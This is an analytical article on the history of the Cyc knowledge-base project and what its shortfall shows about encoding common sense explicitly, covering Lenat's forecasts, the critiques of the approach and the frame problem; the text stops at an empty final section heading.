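# Cyc as evidence that common sense is hard to specify explicitly

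## What did Cyc try to write down, and how far did it get?

Cyc is an artificial intelligence project that aimed to write human common sense as sentences in formal logic, so that a computer could reason with them. Douglas Lenat, an American computer scientist, began it in 1984 at the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation (MCC), a research consortium in Austin, Texas, and led it until his death in 2023. His company, Cycorp, has developed and sold the system since the mid-1990s. Cyc grew very large, but it never became the self-teaching general intelligence that Lenat had predicted. People often cite it as proof that nobody can write common sense down, and the same reasoning bears on whether anyone could write down human values for an AI system to follow. How strong this evidence is depends on what Lenat's team tried to encode, what they predicted, and what they achieved.

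### Knowledge that nobody bothers to state

Common sense here means what nearly everyone knows about objects, people, time and action, and therefore rarely states. *CYC* (Lenat, 1995) gives several examples: nobody can eat while asleep; you can usually see other people's noses, but not their hearts; you cannot remember something that has not happened yet; and half a lump of peanut butter is still a lump of peanut butter, but half a table is not a table. Even children's encyclopedias leave such facts out, and an adult told one of them would probably feel confused or insulted.

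Lenat came to this material after two earlier programs had stalled, according to Yuxi Liu's *Cyc* (2025), a critical history of the project. The first, AM (for "Automated Mathematician"), was his doctoral work of 1976. It started with 115 concepts from set theory and about 250 heuristics, or rules of thumb, for combining concepts and judging which combinations were interesting. It rediscovered prime numbers and Goldbach's conjecture, then stopped producing new results. Lenat could revive it by adding heuristics by hand, but only briefly. His next program, EURISKO, could also search for new heuristics. It became famous for designing the fleets that won a space-battle game tournament in 1981 and again in 1982 (Lenat gave himself 60% of the credit for the first win and the program 40%). EURISKO stalled too, because its heuristics for finding new heuristics were also exhausted. Lenat concluded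 that people avoid this kind of exhaustion because they can draw analogies from an enormous stock of everyday knowledge.

Expert systems, the commercial AI of the 1980s, had a related weakness. They applied rules collected from specialists in one narrow field, and they failed on cases outside it. *CYC* (Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd, 1985), the paper that set out the original plan, showed why with a medical rule: if the doctor asks "do you have X?" and the patient says yes, conclude that the patient has X. The rule looks sensible only because the reader already knows what doctors, patients and questions are. The program has none of this knowledge, and it would run the same way if meaningless codes replaced the words in the rule. When a patient lies about drug use, a programmer has to patch the rule by hand.

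Their remedy was to connect the rule to general knowledge. In the worked example, an interview question is a kind of asking, which is a kind of communicating, which involves remembering. The entries for these general concepts include conditions: the listener must understand the speaker, each side must want to convey the message, and the memory must be accurate. By negating each condition, the program can list ways the rule can fail without a programmer having to foresee them. For example, the patient may have misunderstood the question, not wanted to give the true answer, or remembered wrongly.

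### The plan, and the turn to the white space

Lenat compared his strategy to priming a pump. People would first enter knowledge by hand, until the program had enough to understand ordinary writing. Cyc would then learn by reading, with less and less human help. Once it had caught up with what people already knew, it would run its own experiments. Entering knowledge by hand had to come first because reading seems to require the same knowledge one hopes to gain from it. Lenat illustrated this with the word "pen", which means one thing in "the box is in the pen" and another in "the pen is in the box". A reader who knows the usual sizes of boxes, writing pens and enclosures can easily understand both sentences.

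The first stage of the 1985 plan was to encode a one-volume desk encyclopedia. A small team would start with about 400 articles, chosen to be as different from one another as possible. A larger staff of 10 to 50 people would then add the other 99%, about 30,000 articles, by copying the nearest existing entry and editing it. The entry for Britannia metal, for instance, would start as a copy of the one for pewter. Lenat and colleagues estimated that, at one paragraph per person per day, the work would take about 150 person-years, spread over roughly a decade.

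In the autumn of 1985, the average article still required dozens of new common-sense entries. They expected this to fall to about one new entry for every ten articles once they had encoded a few thousand articles. If the rate did not fall, they wrote, that would be "an interesting finding about common sense", and they might need another way to organize the knowledge to keep it from exploding in size.

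The first article the team tried was a three-sentence entry on coke, the fuel. The stated facts were easy enough to record: coke is gray, hard and porous, it is mostly carbon, and it is left over when coal is heated without air. Then they wrote down the unstated knowledge the article relied on, such as that splitting a piece of coke gives you two pieces of coke, that fuel gets used up, and that people run an industrial process because its output is worth more to them than its inputs. The team was surprised by how much of this knowledge concerned economics and human motives.

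The team went further in that direction with two sentences from the AI pioneer John McCarthy: "Napoleon died on St. Helena. Wellington was saddened." A reader infers at once that Wellington was still alive and had heard the news. To justify the second inference, the team had to record that news of famous people's deaths travels, especially to their rivals. To explain why it travels, they had to add curiosity and the wish to seem important, and they ended up drafting a tree of human goals, with the preservation of the species, self-preservation and emotional well-being at the top. They called the tree incomplete and naive, but useful.

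By 1990 the supporting material had become the main job. Lenat described the change as one "from the black to the white", from the printed ink of the encyclopedia to the white space around it, meaning everything a reader must already know to understand the text. This was a better target, given what he wanted, but once the team stopped working through articles, it is hard to see how anyone could have checked the prediction about new entries per article as originally stated.

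### Putting one sentence into logic

Translating English into a formal language requires settling many questions of meaning that the English leaves open. The 1985 paper gives the example "Grebes have small wings". "Small" could mean small compared with a meter stick, with the wings of other water birds, or with the rest of the grebe. Lenat and colleagues counted six possible meanings and gave each its own representation. In the article they were encoding, the sentence had the sixth meaning, that a grebe's wings are small in proportion to its body by the standards of aquatic birds.

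At first the team stored knowledge in frames, which are records with named slots ("color: gray"). Frames were poorly suited to relations among three things, such as Austin lying between Dallas and San Antonio, and to beliefs about what somebody else wants. So the team switched to CycL, a language based on predicate logic, the standard formal notation for statements about objects and their relations.

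Take the sentence "John gave Mary a book", which Liu uses to show how CycL handles events. The obvious translation treats giving as a relation with three places, one each for the giver, the receiver and the thing given. In simplified notation:

```
(gives John Mary Book1)
```

Now suppose that John gave Mary the book last August. The relation has three places and all of them are full. One could redefine "gives" with a fourth place for the date, but then somebody will want to add that it happened in a library, or that John was happy about it, and each addition means another redefinition. The solution, which comes from the philosopher Donald Davidson, is to treat the giving as a thing in its own right and attach the details to it one at a time:

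```
(isa Event1 Giving)
(giver Event1 John)
(receiver Event1 Mary)
(objectGiven Event1 Book1)
(date Event1 August1994)
```

The library now needs only one more line. Even this short sentence takes five assertions, and whoever enters it has to replace "last August" with an actual date (1994 is an arbitrary choice), because the year depends on when the speaker was talking.

Most such assertions are default rules, which hold unless something more specific overrides them. For example, the fact that a particular dog has lost a leg overrides the rule "Dogs have four legs." The team first tried attaching a numerical certainty to every assertion. Lenat reports that this became unmanageable with dozens of people making up numbers for hundreds of thousands of rules, and that Cyc switched to collecting the arguments for and against a conclusion and comparing them.

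Other conflicts come from a change of circumstances. You can see people's noses, but in total darkness you cannot see anything. Cyc keeps these two assertions in separate microtheories, which are named contexts with their own assumptions. The microtheory containing the assertion about noses assumes there is enough light. Assertions must be consistent within a microtheory but may conflict across microtheories. By 2010, according to Liu, Cyc had more than 20,000 microtheories.

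### Forecasts and results

Nearly every figure for Cyc's size and cost goes back to Lenat or Cycorp. Liu combined scattered numbers from papers, talks and press interviews into a single series and compiled the totals for 2022. Two other sources date from the company's commercial years. In MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years’ Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016), Lenat spoke of "the doneness of Cyc" and said that most of what remained to be entered belonged to specialist fields such as finance or oncology. Cycorp's *Technology Overview*, a brochure from about 2021, gives a later count by the company.

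| Year | Forecast or announcement | What followed | Whose figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1985 | 400 encyclopedia articles, then about 30,000; about 150 person-years within a decade | By 1990 the team had turned from articles to unstated knowledge | Forecast: Lenat and colleagues; outcome: Liu |
| 1986 | At least 250,000 rules and 1,000 person-years | More than 2,000 person-years by about 2021 | Forecast: Lenat; outcome: Cycorp |
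| 1990 | Pump primed by about 1995 | In 1995, about a million assertions after 100 person-years; learning by reading still to come | Forecast: Lenat, as reported by Liu; outcome: Lenat |
| 2001 | 10 million assertions in 2002 and 100 million by 2007 | About 15 million in 2015 | Both from Lenat, collected by Liu |
| 2016 | Cyc essentially done | More than 25 million assertions by about 2021 | Announcement: Lenat in MIT Technology Review; outcome: Cycorp |
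| 2022 | – | About 30 million assertions, $200 million and 2,000 person-years | Compiled by Liu |

The 1995 row is the most telling. Lenat's article of that year says that priming the pump would take a million hand-written axioms, and reports that the team had entered about that many. By his own account, then, they had reached the threshold, and he expected great progress in reading and learning over the next ten years. That progress did not come, and his later figures were higher. A 1991 press report had already put the break-even point at 10 million facts. In 2001 Lenat estimated that a typical person knows 100 million things, and he hoped that volunteers on the internet would supply most of them. In 2015 he said the pump was 95% primed, at 15 million. These figures do not all measure the same thing, but none of the assertion counts predicted when Cyc would begin to learn by itself.

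Lenat himself said that the number of assertions is a misleading measure of how much a knowledge base covers. Cyc had entries for about a thousand occupations. One general assertion, that two occupations are usually unrelated unless one is a special case of the other, made a million separate ones such as "surgeons are rarely masons" unnecessary. A well-organized knowledge base can therefore be smaller than a badly organized one that covers the same knowledge.

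Growth after 2015 is even harder to interpret. Liu estimates that the cost per assertion fell from about $5 in the years up to 2010 to about $0.70 after 2015. Cyc's existing knowledge may have begun to help it acquire more, at least a little. Or Cycorp may mostly have been formalizing its customers' business rules, which were already written down and are much easier to encode than common sense. Liu finds ordinary explanations of this kind sufficient, and they look more likely, given how modest the gain is for thirty years of work.

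The amount spent on Cyc is also uncertain. Cycorp's brochure gives a figure of a quarter of a billion dollars, somewhat above Liu's total. Cycorp says on its website that $100 million went into Cyc in the first decade, which is hard to reconcile with Liu's figure of $60 million for the whole period up to 2002.

The later stages of the plan are easier to judge. Cycorp's brochure still calls natural language understanding "the next frontier", some 25 years after Cyc was due to start learning from text. Liu found no sign of the final stage, in which Cyc would make discoveries by experiment.

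Nobody outside Cycorp can say with confidence how much common sense the knowledge base contains. Cycorp released a partial version, OpenCyc, in 2001 and withdrew it in 2017, and a larger version for researchers closed in 2019. The Cyc project never published results on public benchmarks. In *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World*, Wolfram (2023) called Cyc "a magnificent experiment" but admitted that he had never managed to use it himself.

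### What Cycorp sold

MCC funded Cyc for its first ten years. MCC's member companies, including Motorola, Kodak and Hewlett-Packard, feared losing the computer market to Japan, and as Stanford Magazine recounts, they had plenty of cash for long-term projects. After the spin-off, Cycorp relied on contracts for income, and until about 2010 roughly half of that income came from the US government.

Only two of the resulting systems have a detailed public record. One was a terrorism database that ran from 2004 to 2008 and had entries on more than 2,000 people and 6,500 attacks. Analysts could query it in restricted English. The other, built for the Cleveland Clinic from 2007, turned medical researchers' questions into database queries. Cycorp also lists an oil company that used Cyc to monitor production, a hospital operator that used it to plan staffing, and a bank that used it to check compliance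 with regulations.

The Cleveland system is a commercial application of Cyc's common sense. Suppose a user requests patients who had appendectomies in 2016 and 2017. Read literally, this means patients who had their appendix removed twice. Cyc contained the rule that a part, once removed, generally cannot be removed again, so it could infer that "and" meant "or". According to Cycorp, more than 95% of the knowledge used in a typical answer had been in Cyc for years before the application existed.

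That is decent evidence that the general knowledge was used, but it doesn't show whether customers needed it. Lenat wrote in 1995 that "nobody knows" how far they would get with something simpler, and he expected experience to settle the question. Cycorp's percentage can't settle it, because it involves no comparison with a simpler system. Liu looked for such evidence and concluded that the known applications did much the same job as ordinary expert systems and data-integration products from firms like Oracle and IBM, with no visible advantage from Cyc's common sense.

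Cycorp has continued since its founder's death. At the end of 2024, its website still described it as an Austin company of computer scientists, logicians and language specialists, with "Machine Reasoning" as its product.

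## Why did Cyc fall short of its goal?

People who cite Cyc as proof that nobody can write common sense down are reasoning from a failure to its best explanation. Step by step, the argument is:

1. A capable team with decades of funding tried to encode common sense as explicit statements.
2. The team missed its own goal, a program that would learn by reading and later by experiment.
3. The best explanation is that common sense resists explicit encoding.

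The first two premises are fairly safe. But Cyc was one team's attempt at one plan, and the plan was unlikely to succeed. Lenat (1995) recalled that he and his colleague Mary Shepherd began "knowing we had little chance of success". Its failure is therefore weak evidence that the goal is unreachable. The argument depends mostly on the third premise, which has serious alternatives: the method may have been wrong, the job may be unfinished, or outsiders may be unable to tell.

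### Writing, finding and linking

"Hard to encode" can mean three things. Somebody has to write the knowledge down. A program then has to find the few statements relevant to a question among millions. And something has to link the statements to ordinary language, or the program cannot understand a question, let alone a book.

Writing down common-sense knowledge was the part of the project that went best. *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* (2023), which Lenat, in the last months of his life, wrote with the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, describes the routine. Cycorp's staff read random texts and looked for places where the writer relied on the reader's knowledge. One example is "The horse was led into the barn while its head was still wet". Readers know that the head is the horse's, and if "roof" replaces "head", they know that the roof is the barn's. The staff member writes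 down that horses have heads and barns have roofs, then generalizes the first fact as far as possible, to say that animals have heads, normally one each, and keep the same one for life. The work was slow, but people could do it, and they kept doing it for decades.

Finding the right statements was harder. Suppose a person sees their daughter take her first step. Is the person smiling? Lenat and Marcus derive the answer from six rules:

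- A daughter is one of your children.
- People love their children.
- A first step is a significant achievement.
- Someone who sees an event knows who did what.
- Learning that someone you love has achieved something significant makes you happy.
- Happy people smile.

The program starts by assuming that the person is not smiling. It combines statements two at a time, adding each conclusion to the set, until it reaches a contradiction. The assumption must then be false, so the person is very probably smiling. This is quick with six rules, but 30 million assertions form about 450 trillion pairs at the first step alone. In nearly all of these pairs the two assertions are unrelated, so the program needs a way to skip them.

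Wolfram had the impression that Lenat at first saw this search as the main problem. Cyc had a general theorem prover, a program that could in principle work through any set of assertions in CycL. But Lenat reports that more than a million queries in a row timed out after reaching the prover, and that Cycorp quietly turned it off around 2013. Cyc relied instead on special-purpose reasoners, which grew in number from 20 in 1989 to more than 1,100 by 2023. One of them stores every chain of "is located in" ahead of time, so it can look up whether Austin is in the Milky Way without deriving it link by link. When Cyc was too slow on a new application, the staff showed its reasoning to human experts, asked how they avoided such a cumbersome route, and often built another reasoner from the answer. Much of what made the knowledge usable was therefore in hand-made programs outside the assertions, and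 the staff had to keep adding to them.

Speed is only part of the difficulty. In *Evaluating CYC* (2016), Ernest Davis pointed out that a program with enough rules must still avoid being distracted by the wrong ones, and he thought this was probably the harder part. Davis is a computer scientist who has worked on common-sense reasoning for decades and is sympathetic to Cyc's general approach.

Cyc did worst at connecting its knowledge to natural language, and Lenat's whole plan depended on that connection. Liu collected the few accuracy figures that Cyc's developers published. In 1994 they reported that Cyc's grammar module could handle about 75% of the sentences in a typical issue of *USA Today*. A second module could translate most of those into CycL, provided Cyc already had all the proper names. *Common Sense Reasoning* (Panton, Matuszek and colleagues, 2006), a Cycorp paper that Liu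 cites, describes a system that combined several parsers and used Cyc to check the results. Human reviewers judged about half of its sentences correct. The two tests are too different to show a trend, but twelve more years of added knowledge had not made reading reliable. In 2023 Lenat and Marcus still called Cyc's language understanding "often not good enough".

Cycorp's applications worked around the problem. MIT Technology Review described the Cleveland Clinic system as accepting requests like "Find patients with bacteria after a pericardial window," but according to Liu, users typed in a restricted style and then built the formal query by clicking on fragments the program suggested.

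The third premise is therefore too coarse. This evidence suggests that people can write down a great deal of common sense, but that programs have trouble using it. A defender of the premise could reasonably reply that knowledge isn't usefully encoded if no program can find it or connect it to a sentence. But that reply makes the premise a claim about reasoning and language as much as about common sense.

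### Dreyfus, Smith and the limits of statements

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued that common sense is mostly skill, and that skill does not consist of statements. In the introduction to *What Computers Still Can't Do* (1992), he discussed an example of Lenat's: "Mary saw a dog in the window. She wanted it." Lenat argued that a program needs facts about dogs and windows to work out what "it" refers to, and more facts if the second sentence becomes "She smashed it" or "She pressed her nose up against it". Dreyfus replied that readers imagine themselves in Mary's place, drawing on their own sense of wanting something and of how to get closer to a thing behind glass. On this view, a list of facts describes afterwards what people do without it, and a longer list would not produce the ability because someone can always vary the sentence again.

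Brian Cantwell Smith, a philosopher and computer scientist, made a different criticism in *The Owl and the Electric Encyclopedia* (1991), his reply to a paper by Lenat and Edward Feigenbaum, a pioneer of expert systems. He argued that they had jumped from the plausible intuition that intelligence takes a lot of knowledge to a detailed scheme for entering it, without a theory of how symbols in a machine come to be about anything. What a statement means depends partly on who uses it, where, and for what purpose. Readers of a printed encyclopedia supply all of this context themselves, whereas Cyc's staff supplied much of it, for example when they replaced "last August" with a date.

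Lenat conceded part of Dreyfus's view. He and Marcus remark in passing that even English may be unable to express what a cat looks like or how to use a can opener, and CycL could hardly do better. Cyc also steadily needed new reasoners, which fits Dreyfus's view because each one captured a way of proceeding that the assertions had left out.

The best reply is that a machine need not work the way people do. When someone had stated the relevant rule, such as the one about removed body parts that the Cleveland system used, Cyc drew the sensible conclusion without imagining anything. Dreyfus also tied common sense to having a body and growing up among people, and language models have since acquired much of it from text. Their success is strong evidence against the part of his argument about bodies. It doesn't refute the part about statements, because these models store what they have learned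 in numerical weights rather than as a list of statements.

### The case against hand-coding

Other critics think common sense can be learned and that Lenat's mistake was to have people type it in. Pedro Domingos, a machine-learning researcher, called Cyc "the most notorious failure in the history of AI". Davis, who quotes the remark, finds the wording harsh but says that much the same opinion is common even among specialists in representing knowledge.

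Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, explained what might be wrong with Cyc's method in a parable, *Artificial Addition* (2007). He imagines people who can add but don't know how addition works, and who try to build a calculator by entering sums one at a time, such as seven plus six is thirteen. The machine fails on every sum they left out. Some conclude that it needs a vast network of arithmetical facts, and others that it should learn the facts by reading, but they all miss the short procedure that generates every sum.

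Cyc's rules contain variables, so one rule can yield millions of conclusions, and in that respect Cyc was not quite such a table. But the parable does fit the way Cyc got its rules. Lenat and Marcus describe somebody writing that different horses don't share a leg, and then generalizing this to "different physical objects don't share physical parts". Generalizing further would be wrong, since different objects often share an owner or a country of origin. Software helped the staff generalize from "horse" to "physical object", but a person had to judge where to stop. Nobody wrote down the procedure the staff used in their heads to generate Cyc's rules.

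Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, argued more broadly in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) that building researchers' knowledge into AI systems helps for a while and then stops helping, and that general methods that exploit growing computing power overtake it. His examples were chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. Sutton and Yudkowsky only partly agree. In his parable, Yudkowsky also mocks people who hope to get addition from a big enough neural network without understanding how addition works, and developments since then have favored Sutton on that point.

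The evidence from language is especially damaging to Lenat, who had insisted that common sense must come before reading and had dismissed neural networks as a search for a "free lunch". Yet by 2023 he and Marcus acknowledged that chatbots conversed better than Cyc, and they proposed using language models to translate English into CycL. They asked GPT-3, an early model of this kind, to translate a question about whether "you" had touched a blue object in Paris on a certain date. Its translation said that the date had touched the object, got several of the relations wrong, and included nothing to represent "you". They still thought it might be easier for Cyc to repair such drafts than to start from the English alone. Liu points out that if translating into CycL takes common sense, and neural networks have none, then they should be useless for the job Lenat wanted to give them.

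Reading therefore did not require a hand-written store, and one of Cyc's size was not enough for it. Whether this supports the third premise depends on which critic is right. In Yudkowsky's example, listing sums is hopeless, but addition has a short, exact specification, so the failure of a list doesn't show whether a specification exists. Sutton believed that the contents of minds are hopelessly complex. If that is true of common sense, there may be no short procedure to find.

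### A finite job, left unfinished

Lenat himself explained the shortfall by saying that common sense is very large but finite, and that the work of entering it can't be avoided. The economist Robin Hanson defended this approach in a 2008 blog post, *I Heart CYC*, during a long public debate with Yudkowsky. He thought that AI depends mostly on amassing a lot of content and that people overrate the search for a brilliant new design.

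Their main reason for thinking the work is manageable is that one general rule can replace many separate facts, as with Cyc's rule about unrelated occupations. A larger example involves facts like "no moose is a mouse." The 10,000 most common kinds of living things form about 50 million pairs, or 100 million if you count each pair in both orders, as Lenat and Marcus do. Entering a fact for each pair would take far too long. Cycorp instead entered the standard biological classification, which took about 10,000 statements, and added a rule to assume that nothing belongs to two kinds unless one is a subtype of the other. Lenat and Marcus credit this sort of generalization with cutting the whole effort from a trillion person-hours to a few million.

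The example is unusually favorable, however. Davis and Marcus (2015) note in *Commonsense Reasoning and Commonsense Knowledge in Artificial Intelligence* that the animal kingdom forms a neat tree, but most other classifications do not. Galileo was a physicist, an astronomer, a professor of mathematics and a native of Pisa, which would be impossible if the same rule applied to categories of people. They also show how hard it is to decide how general a rule should be. If you stick a pin into a carrot, the carrot gets a hole and the pin does not. Nobody had a general way to decide whether the rule should also cover staples in paper, a spade in the ground, a finger pushed through a knitted mitten, or a pin in water, where the hole closes at once.

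They also suspected that common sense has a long tail, with a huge number of facts that each matter very rarely. For example, a robot waiter should not serve wine in a glass with a dead cockroach in it, but it will hardly ever need this fact. With a long tail, progress is fast at first and then gets slower and slower, and a half-finished knowledge base may be of little use. This helps Lenat explain why Cyc had achieved so little for its size, but it also makes it difficult to say when the job would be done.

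Labor time suggests that Cyc's cost per assertion fell because the later material was easier, not because existing knowledge was speeding up the work and bringing the end closer. Cyc took 2,000 person-years, which is about 4 million working hours, or eight minutes for each of 30 million assertions. Lenat's early estimate for a single rule, including testing, was about 80 minutes. At Cycorp's labor costs, the $0.70 that Liu estimates for an assertion after 2015 pays for less than a minute of work. Lenat and Marcus write that almost all the assertions are general rules of thumb, written by hand and individually checked. That description can't be true of most of the later ones unless the staff became enormously faster.

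The 95% reuse that Cycorp reported for the Cleveland Clinic is better evidence for Lenat, because his theory predicts it. But the percentage counts every assertion equally, and a long chain of reasoning can include many trivial steps (a valve is a device, a device is an object) for each substantive one. In a 2019 talk that Liu cites, Lenat also said the project had needed 120,000 new assertions. That was only about 0.5% of the knowledge base, but it is a lot of new material for questions about heart surgery and related procedures.

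Cycorp's technology came closest to an open exam in the pilot of Project Halo, which Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen's company, Vulcan, paid for in 2003. Teams from Cycorp, the research institute SRI and the German firm Ontoprise each had about four months to formalize the same 70 pages of a chemistry syllabus for advanced high-school students. Their systems then had to answer new exam questions and justify the answers. *Project Halo* (Friedland et al., 2004) reported that all three performed at about the level of the median human candidate, with Cycorp's system behind the other two. Formalizing the syllabus cost around $10,000 per page.

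The pilot showed that people can encode a bounded subject well enough for a system to answer unfamiliar questions, though encoding a thousand-page textbook at the same rate would cost $10 million. It provides much less evidence about common sense, because the syllabus was already written down. The teams' own engineers also translated the questions into formal language, so the pilot did not test whether the systems could interpret English. Cycorp's existing store of general knowledge gave it no visible advantage, but a chemistry exam may not require much general knowledge.

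Some researchers want to try again under different conditions. *A Community-driven vision for a new Knowledge Resource for AI* (Chaudhri, Baru and colleagues, 2025), which shares two authors with Cycorp's 2006 paper on reading English, reports on a workshop of more than 50 people. It attributes part of Cyc's limited influence to restricted access and proposes an open-source resource, probably run by a nonprofit foundation and divided into modules that engineers could install like any other software. Language models would draft much of the content for people to check, which would remove much of the work of writing it. This would not by itself solve the other two difficulties, which the paper lists as open problems. Reasoning systems must learn to ignore irrelevant facts, and formal theories still have no good way to distinguish "contains" in "the bottle contains wine" from "contains" in "the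 wine contains alcohol".

### Without an open test

Outsiders do not know even roughly how much common sense Cyc had, as Davis and Marcus argued in 2015, and all these explanations depend on knowing that. Several organizations had evaluated Cyc privately but had not released the results. It was unclear what share of the knowledge base concerned common sense rather than subjects like medical records or terrorism. The last public version, OpenCyc 4.0, had about 2 million facts, mostly simple statements about which categories belong to which.

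Part of the problem is that the easy test is uninformative. One can ask two things about a knowledge base:

```
precision = true assertions in it / all assertions in it
coverage  = common sense in it / all common sense
```

You can estimate a knowledge base's precision by checking whether a few hundred randomly chosen assertions are true. Davis presumed that nearly all of Cyc's assertions were true because people wrote them by hand, but a knowledge base containing only ten true sentences would score just as well. The important measure is coverage, the share of common knowledge that Cyc contains. Nobody can estimate that share without a list of everything that everyone knows, or at least a representative sample. Neither exists, and compiling the list would itself be most of Cyc's work.

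Outsiders have had limited access to Cyc's knowledge base, which makes it hard to claim confidently that Cyc had too little knowledge, or the wrong kind. Even without that access, it is clear that Lenat predicted Cyc would learn by reading and that it did not. Cycorp also had strong commercial reasons to publish any striking result, so its long secrecy makes it less likely that it had one, although, as Davis observed, customers kept paying for some reason. This evidence is enough to reject Lenat's forecast that reading would follow from a large enough store of knowledge, at least at any size Cyc reached, but it does not settle whether the remaining obstacle was missing knowledge, poor search, or knowledge that no statement could capture.

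To find out why Cyc fell short, Davis proposed testing it on a varied set of common-sense inferences and checking, for each failure, whether it had the necessary knowledge. If it did, the testers would establish whether its reasoning was too weak, took too long, or reached a wrong answer. If it didn't, they would measure how much work it took to add the knowledge without spoiling other answers. He estimated that this would take four or five outside experts several months each, spread over a couple of years, plus a few months of one Cycorp employee's time.

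## Do the frame problem, Moravec's paradox and Winograd schemas point the same way?

Writers on Cyc often also mention the frame problem, Moravec's paradox and Winograd schemas. All three concern things that are easy for people and hard for machines, but they don't support the same conclusion about Cyc. The frame problem is directly relevant because it arises when a program reasons from explicit statements, as Cyc does. Moravec's paradox is about seeing and moving, which Cyc never attempted. Winograd schemas were once one of Lenat's best arguments for Cyc, but became evidence against him when language models learned to solve them.

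### What an action leaves alone

John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described the frame problem in 1969, in *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence*. They were trying to prove in logic that a person could phone somebody by looking up the number and dialing it. The proof needed an extra assumption, that a person who has a telephone still has it after looking up a number. Logic does not supply such assumptions, so a program given only the axiom that painting a wall changes its color cannot infer that the wall is still standing afterwards.

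McCarthy and Hayes noted that the number of these assumptions could be as high as the number of actions times the number of changeable facts. A small world with 100 actions and 100 changeable facts could therefore need up to 10,000 statements that an action leaves a fact unchanged, almost all of them too obvious for anyone to think of.

In 1991 the logician Raymond Reiter showed how to avoid most of this work. He wrote one axiom for each fact, called a successor state axiom, which covers everything that can change that fact:

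```
F is true after action A  if and only if
    A makes F true,
    or F was true before A, and A does not make F false
```

Take the fact that a vase is broken. In a simplified version of Reiter's own example, the vase is broken after an action if the action was dropping it, or if it was broken already and the action was not repairing it. Painting the wall is neither dropping nor repairing, so the vase stays as it was, and nobody has to write a statement about vases and paint. In the small world above, 100 of these axioms replace the 10,000 statements. (Reiter needed some others too, for example to state when each action is possible.)

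The saving depends on the words "if and only if". Whoever writes the axiom has to list every action that can break or mend a vase, because the program will treat any other action as leaving the vase's condition unchanged. The title of Reiter's paper calls his solution simple "(Sometimes)". The basic version also leaves out indirect effects, such as clothes moving when someone moves the suitcase they are in.

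In 2001, the journalist Clive Thompson reported an early mistake of Cyc's that shows what happens when such a list has a gap. Cyc's staff had entered the fact that bronze stays bronze whether it is solid or liquid. Cyc then inferred that a bronze statue melted into slag would still be a statue. It had applied a rule about the material to the object, and no assertion blocked the inference because nobody had thought to enter that a statue has to keep roughly its original shape.

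The missing fact is easy to add in Reiter's notation, by putting melting on the list of things that destroy a statue. It is harder to notice that the fact is missing and to decide how far to generalize it. A melted coin is no longer a coin, but melted chocolate is still chocolate, and a crumpled shirt is still a shirt. Reiter's method removes the need to list what stays the same, but somebody still has to know everything that can change, and much of that knowledge is common sense.

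### Cyc and the Yale shooting problem

In 1990, Cyc's developers described their own method for deciding what stays the same. The philosopher Jack Copeland tested it on a standard puzzle, the Yale shooting problem, in *CYC: A Case Study in Ontological Engineering* (1997). An assassin loads a gun, waits two minutes, then fires at Freda from close range. The program is given two default rules, that loaded guns stay loaded and that living people stay alive, and the fact that a shot from a loaded gun kills. It can infer that the gun stayed loaded and Freda is dead, which is an exception to the second rule. It can also infer that Freda is still alive and the gun became unloaded during the wait, which is an exception to the first. Each outcome involves one exception, so the program cannot choose between them by counting exceptions.

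R. V. Guha, who worked on Cyc with Lenat, proposed choosing the version of events with the fewest unexplained changes. Cyc had a causal rule that shooting someone with a loaded gun kills them, and nothing in the story would explain the gun becoming unloaded, so Cyc should conclude that Freda is dead.

Copeland replied that this would fail if somebody added the true assertion that taking out the bullets unloads a gun. Cyc would then have a causal rule for both changes and could no longer choose between them. It doesn't help that nobody in the story took out the bullets, because the story doesn't state that Freda was shot with a loaded gun either. Whether the gun was loaded is the point at issue. Copeland considered a repair in which Cyc would try to prove that something caused the change, but Cyc's general reasoner was too limited. Even given that one of two things had caused an event, it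 could fail to prove that the event had a cause.

This result is awkward for a project that usually responded to wrong answers by adding more knowledge, but it doesn't show that the knowledge is impossible to state. Reiter's axioms solve the same puzzle easily. Under them, a gun stays loaded until somebody fires or unloads it, so it is still loaded after waiting.

In his 1986 essay *Generality in Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy wrote that nobody knew how to build a common-sense database that any program could use, whether in logic or in another notation. He thought the key difficulty was finding a language that could express such knowledge generally enough, since the axioms people wrote tended to apply too narrowly. He didn't treat the frame problem as the main obstacle.

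### Knowing what is relevant

Philosophers gave the term "frame problem" a broader meaning, which Daniel Dennett explained in 1984 with a story about robots. The first robot learns that its spare battery is in a room with a time bomb. It finds the battery on a wagon and pulls the wagon out, but the bomb is on the wagon too. Its designers build a second robot that works out the consequences of its actions in advance. The bomb goes off just after this robot has proved that moving the wagon will not change the color of the walls. The designers then teach a third robot to tell relevant consequences from irrelevant ones. It sits outside the room, busy ignoring thousands of irrelevant consequences, until the bomb explodes.

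The third robot fails because checking whether each fact is relevant takes as long as thinking about it. Jerry Fodor argued that there may be no general solution, because almost any belief can turn out to be relevant to any other. He also thought that telling a program to assume most facts stay the same wouldn't help. He defined a "fridgeon" as any particle in the universe at a time when his refrigerator is on, so turning the refrigerator on changes a fact about every particle. We ignore these changes because we already know that being a fridgeon doesn't matter, but Fodor saw no formal rule for separating the properties that matter from those that don't.

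Davis's worry that the wrong rules would distract Cyc is a version of this broader problem. It also counts against Lenat's image of priming a pump, because each assertion meant to make learning easier is another that the program may have to rule out.

Cyc's main answer was its collection of specialized reasoners. As Lenat and Marcus describe it, Cyc in effect offers each problem to all of them. The most efficient one that can make progress takes a step, and Cyc repeats the process on what remains. Each reasoner bids an amount of time, and Cyc interrupts any that exceeds its bid. One reasoner recognizes quadratic equations and applies the formula. Another recognizes unbalanced chemical equations and passes them to a program that only balances such equations.

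These reasoners don't address the logical frame problem of 1969, which concerns what the axioms must state. They are a partial, practical answer to Dennett's version. A time limit would stop his second robot from proving things about walls forever, but it wouldn't direct the robot's attention to the bomb. The reasoners can direct attention to what matters only in kinds of problem that someone at Cycorp has already recognized and written code for. Putting assertions in separate microtheories also narrows the search, as long as Cyc searches the right ones.

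Fodor's argument is harder to use against Cyc in particular. He aimed it at the idea that the general part of human thought is computation of the usual kind, so it would count against any ordinary computer program, not just one that searches a list of sentences. Yet language models usually pick out what matters in a conversation, even though nobody has written them a rule for relevance or can fully explain how they do it. It is easier to defend the narrower conclusion that relevance is very hard to judge for a program that has to search millions of separate statements by deduction.

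### Perception and movement

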